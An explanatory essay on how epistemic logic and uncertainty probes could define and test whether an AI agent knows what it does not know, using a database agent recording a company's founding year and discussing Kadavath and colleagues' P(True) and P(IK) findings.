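# Uncertainty probes as a basis for requiring that an AI agent know what it does not know

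## What it means for an agent to know that it does not know

A knowledge requirement is a rule that depends on what an agent knows as well as on what it does, such as "Do not act on a fact you do not know, and recognise when you do not know it." People follow such rules, and the rules make equal sense for an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching the web or editing a database. But nobody can check whether an agent complies until "know" is defined for a language model. Logicians have had a precise definition of knowledge since the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers have found signals inside language models that partly predict whether an answer will be correct. They read these signals with small classifiers, here called uncertainty probes, and the hope is that a probe can supply the truth conditions that the logical definition leaves open.

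### Two agents with the same trace

Suppose two agents can each search the web and write entries into a database. Both are asked to record the year a company was founded, and both write the correct year, 1987, without searching. Agent A saw the year many times in its training text, but Agent B saw nothing useful about the company and guessed correctly by luck, from a rough sense of when firms with such names tend to start.

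Suppose agents A and B each make one tool call, which writes the same correct year in an entry. A knows the year, and B guesses it. Their logs are identical, so any rule based only on the order of tool calls will give both agents the same result. If the rule requires a search before writing, both fail, although A had no need to search. Without that rule, both pass, although B made the year up. Checking the entry for accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, because the entry is correct. Requiring both agents to search may not help, since the results might not mention the year. A would then write what it already knew, B would write its guess, and their logs would still match, including the search results.

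The difference is that only A's answer depends on when the company started. If it had started in 1991, A's training text would have been different and A would most likely have written 1991, while B would still have written 1987.

### Knowledge as ruling out alternatives

The logical definition builds on this kind of counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), which follows Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, an agent knows p (written K p) in a situation when p is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information there. In computer science, "compatible" usually means that the agent cannot tell the two situations apart.

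An AI agent's local state is all the information available to it when it chooses an action, including the prompt, earlier tool results and whatever training left in the network. The agent cannot tell two situations apart when its local state is the same in both. A knows the year is 1987 because its local state occurs only when that is the year. B's local state could also occur if the year were 1985 or 1991, so B does not know the year, even if its entry is correct.

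This notion is very demanding because the agent's information has to exclude every possibility of error. There is surely some conceivable world in which all of A's sources copied the same misprint, and if that world counts, A knows nothing about the company either. Whoever writes the requirement therefore has to decide which situations the agent's information must exclude, and much of the philosophical difficulty lies in that decision.

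Often it matters only that an agent knows the answer to a question, whatever the answer is. In *Knowing Whether*, Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch (2013) give the example of a conference organiser who needs to know whether each invited speaker will come, and for whom a firm no is as good as a firm yes. They write Kw p for knowing whether p, which means K p or K ¬p (the agent knows p or knows not-p). Kw p is true when p has the same truth value in every situation the agent considers possible.

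Knowing the founding year is a little different from both. An agent that knows the company did not start in 1850 knows whether it started then, but may still have no idea of the year. For the database, there must be a particular year y such that the agent knows that the founding year is y. In symbols this is ∃y K F(y), where F(y) stands for "the founding year is y" and ∃y for "there is a year y such that". The weaker K ∃y F(y), with the quantifier inside the knowledge operator, means only that the agent knows there is some founding year, which is true of any agent that understands the task.

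van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, tie three principles about K to the shape of the relation "from situation s, the agent considers t possible":

- Truth: if K p, then p. This holds when the agent always considers the actual situation possible (the relation is reflexive).
- Positive introspection: if K p, then K K p. This holds when the relation is transitive, so that whatever is possible from a possible situation is already possible from the actual one.
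- Negative introspection: if ¬K p, then K ¬K p. This holds when the relation is Euclidean: if t and u are both possible from s, then u is possible from t.

The relation of having the same local state satisfies all three. The last is the surprising one, and its proof is short. If B does not know that the year is 1987, there is a situation t in which B has the same local state but the year is different. B also has this local state in every situation it cannot tell from the actual one, so in each of them it cannot exclude t and does not know that the year is 1987. Hence B knows that it does not know this.

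This definition is too easy to satisfy. B guessed without hesitation, yet it still counts as recognising its own ignorance, because under K an agent knows everything that a perfect reasoner could work out from the agent's local state. One repair is algorithmic knowledge, written X p, which requires the agent's own test procedure to return "Yes" when asked whether the agent knows p.

### The case against negative introspection

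Negative introspection is the most disputed of the three among logicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a closed-world assumption, in which the agent has a complete overview of the possible worlds and of its own information. That assumption suits the hyper-rational players of game theory but fits language models poorly, and a 1993 argument by Frans Voorbraak shows why.

Negative introspection is the axiom that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. If we also assume that an agent believes whatever it knows and that its beliefs are consistent, then it can never wrongly believe that it knows something. Suppose an agent believes that it knows the year is 1987, but does not know it. By negative introspection, it knows, and therefore believes, that it does not know the year is 1987, which contradicts its first belief. These assumptions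 rule out confident error, the failure that motivates a knowledge requirement for language models, so negative introspection cannot be part of a test for that failure.

Hintikka objected to negative introspection for a different reason. He defined the alternatives to an agent's present state as the states in which it knows at least as much as it does now. A state in which the agent has read the founding year is therefore an alternative to its state before the search, but the earlier state is not an alternative to the later one, because the agent knew less then. This relation is not symmetric, and negative introspection requires symmetry once truth and positive introspection are assumed.

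Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, calls negative introspection "clearly invalid for humans" and raises a problem that also affects positive introspection. Some agents can reason about sentences that refer to their own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". By a version of Löb's theorem from mathematical logic, such an agent knows p whenever it knows "if I know p, then p is true". The truth axiom supplies that premise for every p, so the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. A requirement about founding years can avoid this problem by excluding self-referential sentences from its language, though Ahrenbach objects that such a language is too limited for human-like reasoners.

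Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) distinguishes lack of information, where an agent weighs several possibilities, from lack of conception, where it has not thought of them at all. An agent that lacks conception neither knows the answer nor knows that it does not know. Suppose the company came out of a merger in 1994, and the registry dates the legal entity from then. An agent that never considers mergers will not notice that the answer could be 1994 rather than 1987.

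Building this into a standard model of knowledge is hard. Schipper gives a compact proof of a theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that shows why. Suppose an agent is unaware of some event. It is then also unaware of its own unawareness. Being unaware of something includes not knowing that one does not know it, so the agent does not know that it does not know of its unawareness. But no agent ever knows that it is unaware of a specific event. It is therefore true in every situation that the agent does not know of its unawareness, and agents in these models know whatever is true in every situation. So the agent does know that it does not know of its unawareness, which is a contradiction. Agents in these models therefore cannot be unaware of anything.

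Researchers still dispute how much the theorem proves. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that at most one of them is incompatible with standard models. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening one axiom. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, instead redefine ignorance so that an agent is ignorant whether p if it considers both answers possible or does not grasp the topic of p. In an example they borrow from Robert Stalnaker, William III of England had a view on whether England could avoid war with France, but none on whether it could avoid nuclear war. In the database task, the prompt itself raises the question of the year, so failing to conceive of a question matters less for the year than for follow-up questions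 that nobody wrote down, such as which of two legal entities the task refers to.

### Ignorance of ignorance

With negative introspection gone, not knowing splits into two conditions. Let p be "the founding year is 1987".

| Condition | In symbols | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | K p | It can rule out every year except 1987. |
| Not knowing | ¬K p | At least one other year is still possible. |
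| Knowing that one does not know | K ¬K p | Another year is possible, and the agent can rule out that it knows the year is 1987. |
| Not knowing that one does not know | ¬K p ∧ ¬K ¬K p | Another year is possible, but for all the agent can tell, it does know that the year is 1987. |

An agent that knows p is false also satisfies ¬K p, but it is not ignorant about p. *Ignorance of ignorance* (Fine, 2017) therefore uses ignorance whether p, written I p, which means that the agent knows neither p nor ¬p. An agent is second-order ignorant when it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p, written I I p. It is "Rumsfeld ignorant", after Donald Rumsfeld's remark about unknown unknowns, when it is ignorant whether p and does not know that it is, written I p ∧ ¬K I p.

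Two situations show how an agent can be ignorant without knowing it. In the good situation, the company started in 1987, the agent learned this from solid sources, and it can rule out every other situation. In the bad situation, the company started in 1978, the agent has only a garbled trace of the digits, and it cannot rule out that it is in the good situation. In the bad situation, then, it does not know whether the year is 1987. It also does not know that it is ignorant, because it considers it possible that it is in the good situation, where it knows the year. The example requires that the agent can rule out the bad situation from the good one but cannot rule out the good situation from the bad one. Sameness of local state cannot produce this asymmetry, because if the first situation has the same local state as the second, the second has the same local state as the first.

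Fine's main result is that an agent cannot know that it is second-order ignorant, meaning ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. The proof starts from Rumsfeld ignorance, which is being ignorant whether p without knowing it. Suppose an agent knew "I am ignorant whether p, and I do not know that I am". It would then know the first half, that it is ignorant. But whatever it knows is true, so the second half is true as well, and it does not know that it is ignorant. This contradiction relies only on the truth axiom and the assumption that knowing a conjunction means knowing its parts. The next step needs positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. An agent that knows whether p therefore knows that it is not ignorant whether p, so it is not second-order ignorant. It follows that a second-order ignorant agent is ignorant whether p and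 does not know that it is. Second-order ignorance thus implies Rumsfeld ignorance, and an agent cannot know that it has either.

The full result thus needs a reflexive and transitive relation, the system logicians call S4. In S4, an agent is in one of three states: it is not ignorant, it is knowingly ignorant, or it is ignorant at every order. Adding negative introspection gives the stronger system S5, in which an agent knows of all its ignorance, so the problem does not arise. Fine shows that if positive introspection is dropped instead, an agent can consistently know of its ignorance at any order.

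Positive introspection is open to doubt. Timothy Williamson rejects it for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reports that Hintikka defended it only for a very strong, idealised concept of knowledge. For a language model, it is safer to rely on the claim about Rumsfeld ignorance, which does not require positive introspection. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan, 2025) also finds that this claim is robust when ignorance and knowledge are defined on two different relations, one contained in the other. Rumsfeld ignorance then no longer implies second-order ignorance, but both remain unknowable in reflexive and transitive models.

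It is therefore futile to prompt an agent with "which founding years do you not know that you do not know?" If the agent knew that a company's founding year belonged in the answer, it would know that it did not know that year, and the year would no longer belong. Asking about a batch does not help, because Fine proves that in S4 an agent cannot know that it is second-order ignorant about at least one item on a finite list. The agent also cannot always list everything it knows and count the rest as unknown, because it may be unable to know that the list is complete.

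*Don't We Know What We Don't Know?*, St Petersburg University's announcement of a talk by Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, contains the reply that agents can consistently and justifiably assert that they are ignorant of something without realising it, even though they cannot know this. An agent could reasonably report, "Some of these entries are probably wrong in ways I cannot see." The contradiction also arises only when the agent is supposed to know this about itself. An outside observer can know that another agent is ignorant and does not realise it. A developer who reads a probe is such an observer, so a probe might reveal an unknown unknown that no self-report could.

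### Three versions of the requirement

The rule from the opening can mean at least three things for the database agent.

1. The write rule: the agent writes only what it knows. Whenever it writes y, K F(y) is true.
2. The search rule: if the agent does not know the year, it searches before it writes.
3. The recognition rule: if the agent does not know the year, it knows that it does not know before it acts. In symbols, ¬∃y K F(y) requires K ¬∃y K F(y).

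An agent can satisfy one of the search, write and recognition rules without satisfying the others. An agent that always searches by design obeys the search rule for every company, but may never recognise that it does not know an answer. If its search finds nothing and it writes a guess, it still obeys the search rule but breaks the write rule. An agent that recognises it does not know the answer and writes 1987 anyway satisfies only the recognition rule. An agent that never writes an answer is useless, but it trivially satisfies the write rule.

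Only the recognition rule depends on the dispute about introspection. In S5 every agent obeys it automatically, so it adds no requirement. In weaker systems an agent can break it, and an agent that does is unable to report the violation. Temporal formulas can make "before" precise, and a monitor can check the order of events against a log. But the log of A and B showed that the K in these rules needs evidence from another source, most obviously from inside the model.

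### Reading and scoring an internal signal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state or activation. This vector carries information about the text so far, which later layers use to choose the next token. For the database agent, one useful hidden state to examine is at the last token before it commits to a tool call. The model computes this vector anyway, so reading it takes little extra computation.

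A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state, a vector h. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and usually uses a function σ to squash the total into a score between 0 and 1: score = σ(w·h + b). To get the weights, a researcher asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, stores a hidden state for each, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits w and b to those marks. A fair test then uses questions left out of the fitting. Because the researcher marks B's lucky 1987 as correct, just like A's, the probe learns to predict whether an answer is right, which is close to but not the same as whether the model knows it.

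AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order counts, halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC also does not determine where to put the threshold below which the agent should search, or how many wrong answers will score above it.

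Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct. A calibrated probe can still be useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, if the model gets 70 per cent of founding years right, a probe that outputs 0.7 for every company is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe can also rank answers well but give them all scores that are too high. Calibration on one set of questions may not hold on another. A probe that is well calibrated for large listed companies may give scores that are far too high for small family firms, and a rule such as "search whenever the score is below 0.9" would then let through many more wrong entries than the threshold suggests.

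## Treating a probe as a fallible test of knowledge

A ban on wrong entries already implies the write rule, the rule that an agent writes only what it knows. An agent that must never write a wrong year must know every year it writes. This is an instance of the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, under which an agent must know that a condition holds if the condition is necessary for its action. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves the principle for a wide class of systems.

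Moses illustrates this with a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. A customer with a large balance asks for a modest sum while the machine is disconnected from the bank, and the machine refuses. The bank's rule is about the balance, not the machine's knowledge. But a machine that pays without knowing the balance will also pay in some possible situation where the account is empty, breaking the rule.

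The general proof works the same way. Suppose an agent acts without knowing that the condition holds. By the definition of K, there is a possible situation in which the agent has the same local state and the condition fails. The local state determines what the agent does, so it also acts in that situation, and the condition was therefore not necessary for acting. Agent B, for example, would have written 1987 whatever the year was, so a correct year was not a necessary condition for its writing.

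### Agents that choose at random

The proof assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it acts. Moses calls such actions "conscious", but the term does not imply awareness. A program that computes each move from its memory satisfies the assumption. A language model usually does not, because it computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. From the same local state, the database agent might write 1987 in one run and call the search tool in another.

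Moses mentions that variants of the principle cover nondeterministic agents, and the principle is easy to adapt for founding years. The company was founded in the past, so the random draw can't affect the year. If the agent has a one-in-three chance of writing 1987 in its present local state, it has the same chance in every situation with that local state, including one where the company was founded in 1991. The agent therefore writes the wrong year in some possible run.

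No real agent can promise never to be wrong, so a usable requirement will specify a probability, such as "when the agent writes 1987, the year is 1987 in at least 99 per cent of cases". Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, show what such a requirement implies about the agent's beliefs. They define degree of belief as the probability that the condition holds (here, that the year is 1987) given everything in the agent's local state. This may differ a lot from any confidence that a model states. Their main theorem is that the agent's average degree of belief when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. So if the agent is right in 99 per cent of the cases where it writes 1987, its average degree of belief in those cases is 0.99.

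A corollary limits how often the agent's belief can fall far below this average. If the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its belief in the condition is at least 1 − ε. For a 99 per cent requirement ε is 0.1, so the agent must have a belief of at least 0.9 on at least 90 per cent of the occasions when it acts. Otherwise, its belief would fall short of certainty by more than 0.01 on average.

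The theorem has an exception that matters for sampled text. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button, and consider the condition "I am not pressing the button". Before the toss, the agent's belief in this condition is one half, yet the condition is false every time it presses. To exclude such cases, Zamir and Moses require that, given the local state, the truth of the condition is independent of whether the agent acts. This holds if the local state determines the action or if the condition concerns only the past and present. "The company started in 1987" therefore meets the requirement, but "The year I am about to write is correct" may not, because the random choice of year helps determine whether it is true. For an agent that samples its output, it is safer to give each year its own condition, so that the agent may write 1987 only if the year is 1987.

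An average can also hide bad decisions. In another of their examples, a sender and a receiver should fire together, but their channel loses each message with probability 0.1. The sender sends two messages. The receiver fires only if at least one arrives, and it reports back "Yes" or "No". The sender always fires, even when it receives a "No" and is therefore certain that the receiver will not. Both still fire in 99 per cent of cases, which meets the required success rate of 95 per cent. If the sender held back on a "No", the success rate among the cases where it fires would rise from 99 to 99.899 per cent. An accurate database agent may behave like this sender, so a high score for correct entries does not show that it holds back when it does not know.

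### Why K does not fit a language model

A rule about correct entries therefore implies a rule about knowledge, but K is hard to use as the definition of knowledge here, partly because it depends on which situations are counted as possible. Moses describes an agent that sends a message, which arrives one step later. The sender knows that the message has arrived if delivery is reliable in every run of the system, but not if messages get lost in some runs, even though the actual events are the same.

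Designers of a network protocol can write down its possible runs because they choose the protocol and decide which faults to allow for. For a language model, the set of possible runs would have to include other ways the world might have been, the training text each would have produced, and the network that training on that text would have produced. Nobody has written down such a set, and whether an agent counts as knowing something depends on what the set includes. If it held only the actual training run and the actual year, even agent B would count as knowing that the year is 1987.

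Research on language models has mostly done without such a set. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers use the word "knowledge" rather haphazardly. Under a common test, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Agent B would pass this test. A model might also complete that sentence with "Berlin" but a reworded version with "Hamburg", which makes it unclear what the model knows.

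Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. In their survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions. One definition requires a justified true belief, and the probability that a calibrated model assigns to its answer might serve as the justification. Another requires that the belief come from a process aimed only at the truth, so a researcher would have to look inside the model to distinguish recall from guessing. Under both definitions, judging what a model knows depends on its internal signals.

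K also makes the recognition rule empty, because "knows that it does not know" becomes equivalent to "does not know". When K is defined by sameness of local state, negative introspection holds automatically, so ¬K p implies K ¬K p. The converse holds because whatever an agent knows is true.

Even a light switch can meet this standard. Moses points out that a switch in the "off" position can count as knowing that the lamp is not lit. If the bulb can burn out, a switch in the "on" position does not know that the lamp is lit, so by the equivalence it knows that it does not know. This is not evidence that the switch recognises its own ignorance, and it would not be evidence that a language model does either.

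K is still useful for stating what a system should achieve. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella treats it as ideal knowledge, suited to specifications, and contrasts it with the knowledge that agents can compute and use.

### Knowledge as the output of a test

*Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, defines this computable kind of knowledge by splitting an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes the data and a sentence p and returns "Yes" if it finds that the agent knows p, "No" if it finds that the agent does not know p, and "?" if it cannot determine which. The agent knows p in this sense, written X p, when the output is "Yes". The sentence p can still be true when the output is "No". If an agent has no idea when the company started, the right output for "the company started in 1987" is "No", even if that is the correct year.

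The algorithm has to be part of the agent's local state because, for any p, one of two trivial rules, "always return Yes" or "always return No", correctly answers whether the agent knows p. The agent could easily run either rule, but it has no real test of its knowledge unless it can tell which one to use. Similarly, if only a developer runs a probe, the developer learns about the agent, but the agent gains no algorithmic knowledge from it.

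Nothing so far requires the test to be correct. A test is sound if it returns "Yes" only when K p is true and "No" only when K p is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a test that always returns "?" is sound. A complete test always returns "Yes" or "No", and if a test is both sound and complete, X p is true exactly when K p is. Halpern and colleagues remark that an unsound test gives something closer to belief, as does Pucella. Most agents don't need a test that is complete for every possible sentence. The database agent needs a "Yes" or "No" only for sentences about founding years, and only just before it writes.

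Because X depends on what an actual procedure returns, introspection is no longer automatic. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, recall a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, there is a model in which the agent's algorithm returns "Yes" to exactly the sentences on the list. If the list omits "I do not know the year", the agent fails to recognise its ignorance. With X, then, an agent can pass or fail the recognition rule, which makes the rule a real requirement again.

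But the outer operator has to be X. Halpern, Moses and Vardi show that ¬X p always implies K ¬X p, because the algorithm and its data both belong to the local state, so a rule with K on the outside would again be trivially true. Let u stand for "the agent does not know the year", where "know" has the ideal sense of K. The recognition rule is: if u is true, X u must be true before the agent acts. A test that always returns "Yes" to u would satisfy this rule but provide no information, so the requirement must also limit false alarms.

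The formula ¬X p is too weak to express recognised ignorance. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) point out that the logic does not distinguish "No" from "?", since X p is false in both cases. So ¬X p holds both for an agent whose test has found that it does not know p and for an agent whose test has found nothing. Halpern and Pucella note that one could extend the logic to separate the two outputs. A simpler fix is to run the test on ¬K p and count only a "Yes" as recognised ignorance.

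| Output for p | What the test has found | X p | Output for ¬K p | X ¬K p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | The agent knows p. | true | "No" | false |
| "No" | The agent does not know p. | false | "Yes" | true |
| "?" | Nothing | false | "?" | false |

The last row depends on how the test handles the negation of a sentence. Halpern and Pucella describe two ways. In one, which the table uses, a "?" for the sentence remains a "?" for its negation. In the other, every output except "Yes" becomes a "Yes" for the negation. With a probe, the choice determines what the agent does with middling scores. Suppose a developer reads a correctness probe's scores above 0.8 as "Yes", those below 0.3 as "No" and everything between as "?". Under the second convention, the agent treats all the middling cases as ignorance and searches. This policy is more cautious, but it gives up soundness, because the agent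 does know some of those answers.

### Evidence from a test that errs

Probes make mistakes in both directions, so they are not sound tests. Halpern and Pucella treat the output of such a test as evidence. In their simplest example, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. He tosses it once and takes heads as a "Yes" to the question whether it is double-headed. A double-headed coin gives "Yes" with probability 1 and a fair coin with probability 1/2. The weight that an output o lends to a hypothesis h is

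w(o, h) = P(o if h is true) ÷ [P(o if h is true) + P(o if h is false)].

A "Yes" therefore gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and the fair one a weight of 1/3. A "No" gives them weights of 0 and 1, because a double-headed coin never lands tails. These weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but they are not probabilities that the hypotheses are true, because the formula does not take into account how common double-headed coins are, which is unknown here.

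Bob can improve his evidence by tossing the coin again. After ten heads in a row, the weight for a double-headed coin is 1024/1025, or about 0.999. Running a linear probe again on the same hidden state adds no evidence, because it gives the same score every time.

A test may also err more often in some situations than in others. Halpern and Pucella consider a robot whose sensor reports the distance to a wall correctly half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time and one unit too high a quarter of the time. The robot's test for "the wall is at most 10 units away" returns "Yes" when the reading is 10 or less. It always returns "Yes" if the true distance is 9 or less, with probability 3/4 at 10, with probability 1/4 at 11, and never at 12 or more. Because the probability of a "Yes" varies with distance even when the hypothesis is true, Halpern and Pucella compute the weight for every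 combination of a distance where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false. This gives weights of 3/4, 4/5 and 1, of which they keep 3/4 as the lower weight and 1 as the upper weight.

Probes should be treated the same way. A probe might flag 95 per cent of the unknown years for obscure firms, but only 60 per cent for firms with familiar-sounding names. It might also wrongly flag between 5 and 20 per cent of known years, depending on the firm. A flag would then have a lower weight of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and an upper weight of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95, a range that a single accuracy figure would hide.

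Halpern and Pucella call a test (α, β)-reliable for a sentence if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α whenever the sentence is true, and with probability at most β whenever it is false. They prove that if the test always gives a definite output and the agent has not already ruled the sentence out, a "Yes" has a weight of at least α ÷ (α + β). For a (3/4, 1/4)-reliable test, that is at least 3/4. If β is 0, a "Yes" proves the sentence true, even if the test misses many true cases.

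Probes have difficulty meeting the definition's condition "in every situation". In Halpern and Pucella's model, chance enters through the algorithm's coin tosses, whereas a probe's output for a given hidden state is fixed. If the probe misses a single unknown year, the probability that it flags that year is 0, so α is 0. A single false alarm makes β equal to 1, and the guaranteed weight falls to zero. Error rates measured on a test set fit the definition only if the randomness comes from which company the task happens to name. "The probe flags 85 per cent of unknown years" is then a statement about random draws from a population of companies, and it may be false for a different population.

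Their example of prime numbers raises a subtler problem. An agent has a number n in its memory and runs a randomised test, which always returns "Yes" for a prime and returns "Yes" for a composite number at most half the time. A "Yes" ought to have a weight of at least 2/3. But n is part of the agent's local state, and arithmetic is the same in every possible situation, so under K the agent already knows whether n is prime and the test is unnecessary. The sentence u has the same problem, because K makes it depend only on the agent's local state.

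Halpern and Pucella address this by letting the agent consider "impossible" worlds, where the usual laws of arithmetic fail and a prime n might be composite. The weight is then at least 2/3, as it should be. Similarly, the database agent can be allowed to be unsure whether its own state amounts to knowledge. A developer who reads the probe doesn't need impossible worlds, because the developer's information already leaves open whether the agent's state amounts to knowledge.

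### From a flag to a probability

To turn a weight into a probability, one needs a base rate, which here is the share of founding years that the agent does not know. If a flag has weight w and the base rate is r, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is ignorant after a flag:

P(u after a flag) = wr ÷ [wr + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

If a probe flags 85 per cent of the years an agent does not know and 15 per cent of the years it does know, a flag has a weight of 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.15) = 0.85. The share of flagged years that the agent does not know also depends on the base rate of ignorance, so it need not be 85 per cent. The table shows the results for 2,000 companies at two base rates.

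| | 5% of years unknown | 50% of years unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown years | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unknown years with a flag | 85 | 850 |
| Known years with a flag | 285 | 150 |
| Share of flagged years that are unknown | 85 of 370, about 23% | 850 of 1,000, or 85% |
| Share of unflagged years that are unknown | 15 of 1,630, about 0.9% | 150 of 1,000, or 15% |

At the 5 per cent base rate, more than three in four flags are false alarms. If a flag only triggers a search, the agent runs 285 unnecessary searches, which may be acceptable. But if a developer counts each flag as a case where the agent "knows that it does not know", the developer is wrong in most cases, because the agent does know the year.

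The unflagged years matter more for the write rule, because the agent writes them without searching. Suppose the agent is required to know at least 99 per cent of them. With a base rate of 5 per cent, it just meets the requirement, although 15 guesses still reach the database. With a base rate of 50 per cent, it fails badly with the same probe. A developer who tests the agent on large listed companies and then gives it a list of small family firms could move from the lower base rate to the higher one without noticing.

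Often nobody knows the base rate. Halpern and Pucella suggest asking which base rates would make the output good enough. In their example, a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable test makes a sentence at least 90 per cent probable if it was at least 1 per cent probable beforehand. The 85/15 probe is far weaker. A flag makes ignorance at least 90 per cent probable only if the agent was ignorant of at least about 61 per cent of the years. The absence of a flag makes knowledge at least 99 per cent probable only if the agent was ignorant of no more than about 5.4 per cent.

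The requirement can state limits like these as conditions of use. A developer can check them by asking the agent about a random sample of companies from the real workload without letting it search, though this will count lucky guesses as knowledge.

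## Asking the model whether it knows

The simplest way to test whether an agent knows a founding year is to ask it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines two measurable quantities based on this idea. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, without reference to any proposed answer. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the tests used pure text predictors, without the later training that turns such models into assistants.

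### Judging a proposed answer

To measure P(True), the researcher first has the model answer a question. In a second prompt, the researcher shows the model the question with its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". If agent B proposes 1987 and then gives "(A)" a probability of 0.4, P(True) for 1987 is 0.4.

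Kadavath and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model picked that option too rarely.

A model has more trouble judging its own answers than answers written by people, probably because it only generates answers it already rates as plausible. The tests covered trivia, missing words in stories, arithmetic, school maths problems and Python code. When the prompt contained no worked examples from the same task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, and was often near 50 per cent. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the average answer, and the difference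 was greater for larger models.

Showing the model several of its own answers helped further. In one prompt, the model sees five "brainstormed ideas" for the third US president, including Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and then judges whether Monroe is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found a significant improvement on all the short-answer tasks, but a smaller one on code and maths problems, which need long answers. For the database agent, a list of 1985, 1987, 1991, 1978 and 1987 would show how much its answers vary, which can't be seen from the single proposal 1987.

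### Predicting success without an answer

The model has to be trained to estimate P(IK). It first answers each trivia question 30 times, and the labels come from how often it is right. If 20 answers are right and 10 are wrong, the training set gets 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The researchers then add a small extra output to the network that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. They train the whole model along with this output, so P(IK) is not a linear probe on an unchanged model.

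Thirty attempts give more information than one. If agent B's guesses scatter and only three of the thirty are 1987, its label is 0.1, even though a single lucky answer would have counted as correct. But if B guesses 1987 every time, its label is 1, the same as A's. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a similar example. A model that names random numbers when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75 per cent of the time, whether or not it knows what "composite" means.

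The table shows how well P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model carried over to other tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent gives 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC / Brier, training on trivia only | AUROC / Brier, training on the first four tasks |
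|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were mostly too low on the new tasks. On the missing-word task they were so low that always predicting 50 per cent would have had a better Brier score. An agent told to search whenever P(IK) is below 0.5 would therefore run many needless searches. On school maths, the broader training made P(IK) overconfident instead of underconfident, which is worse for the write rule.

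P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different texts, using trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore reflects some of what the particular model knows, but a gap of about six points is small when one model knows the answer and the other doesn't.

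### What should change after a search

Once a search returns a reliable registry entry for 1987, agent B's local state rules out every other year, so B goes from guessing the year to knowing it in the sense of K. A test of knowledge has to detect this change, or the agent will keep searching for a fact it already has. The test's result should also stay the same when the search results don't mention the year.

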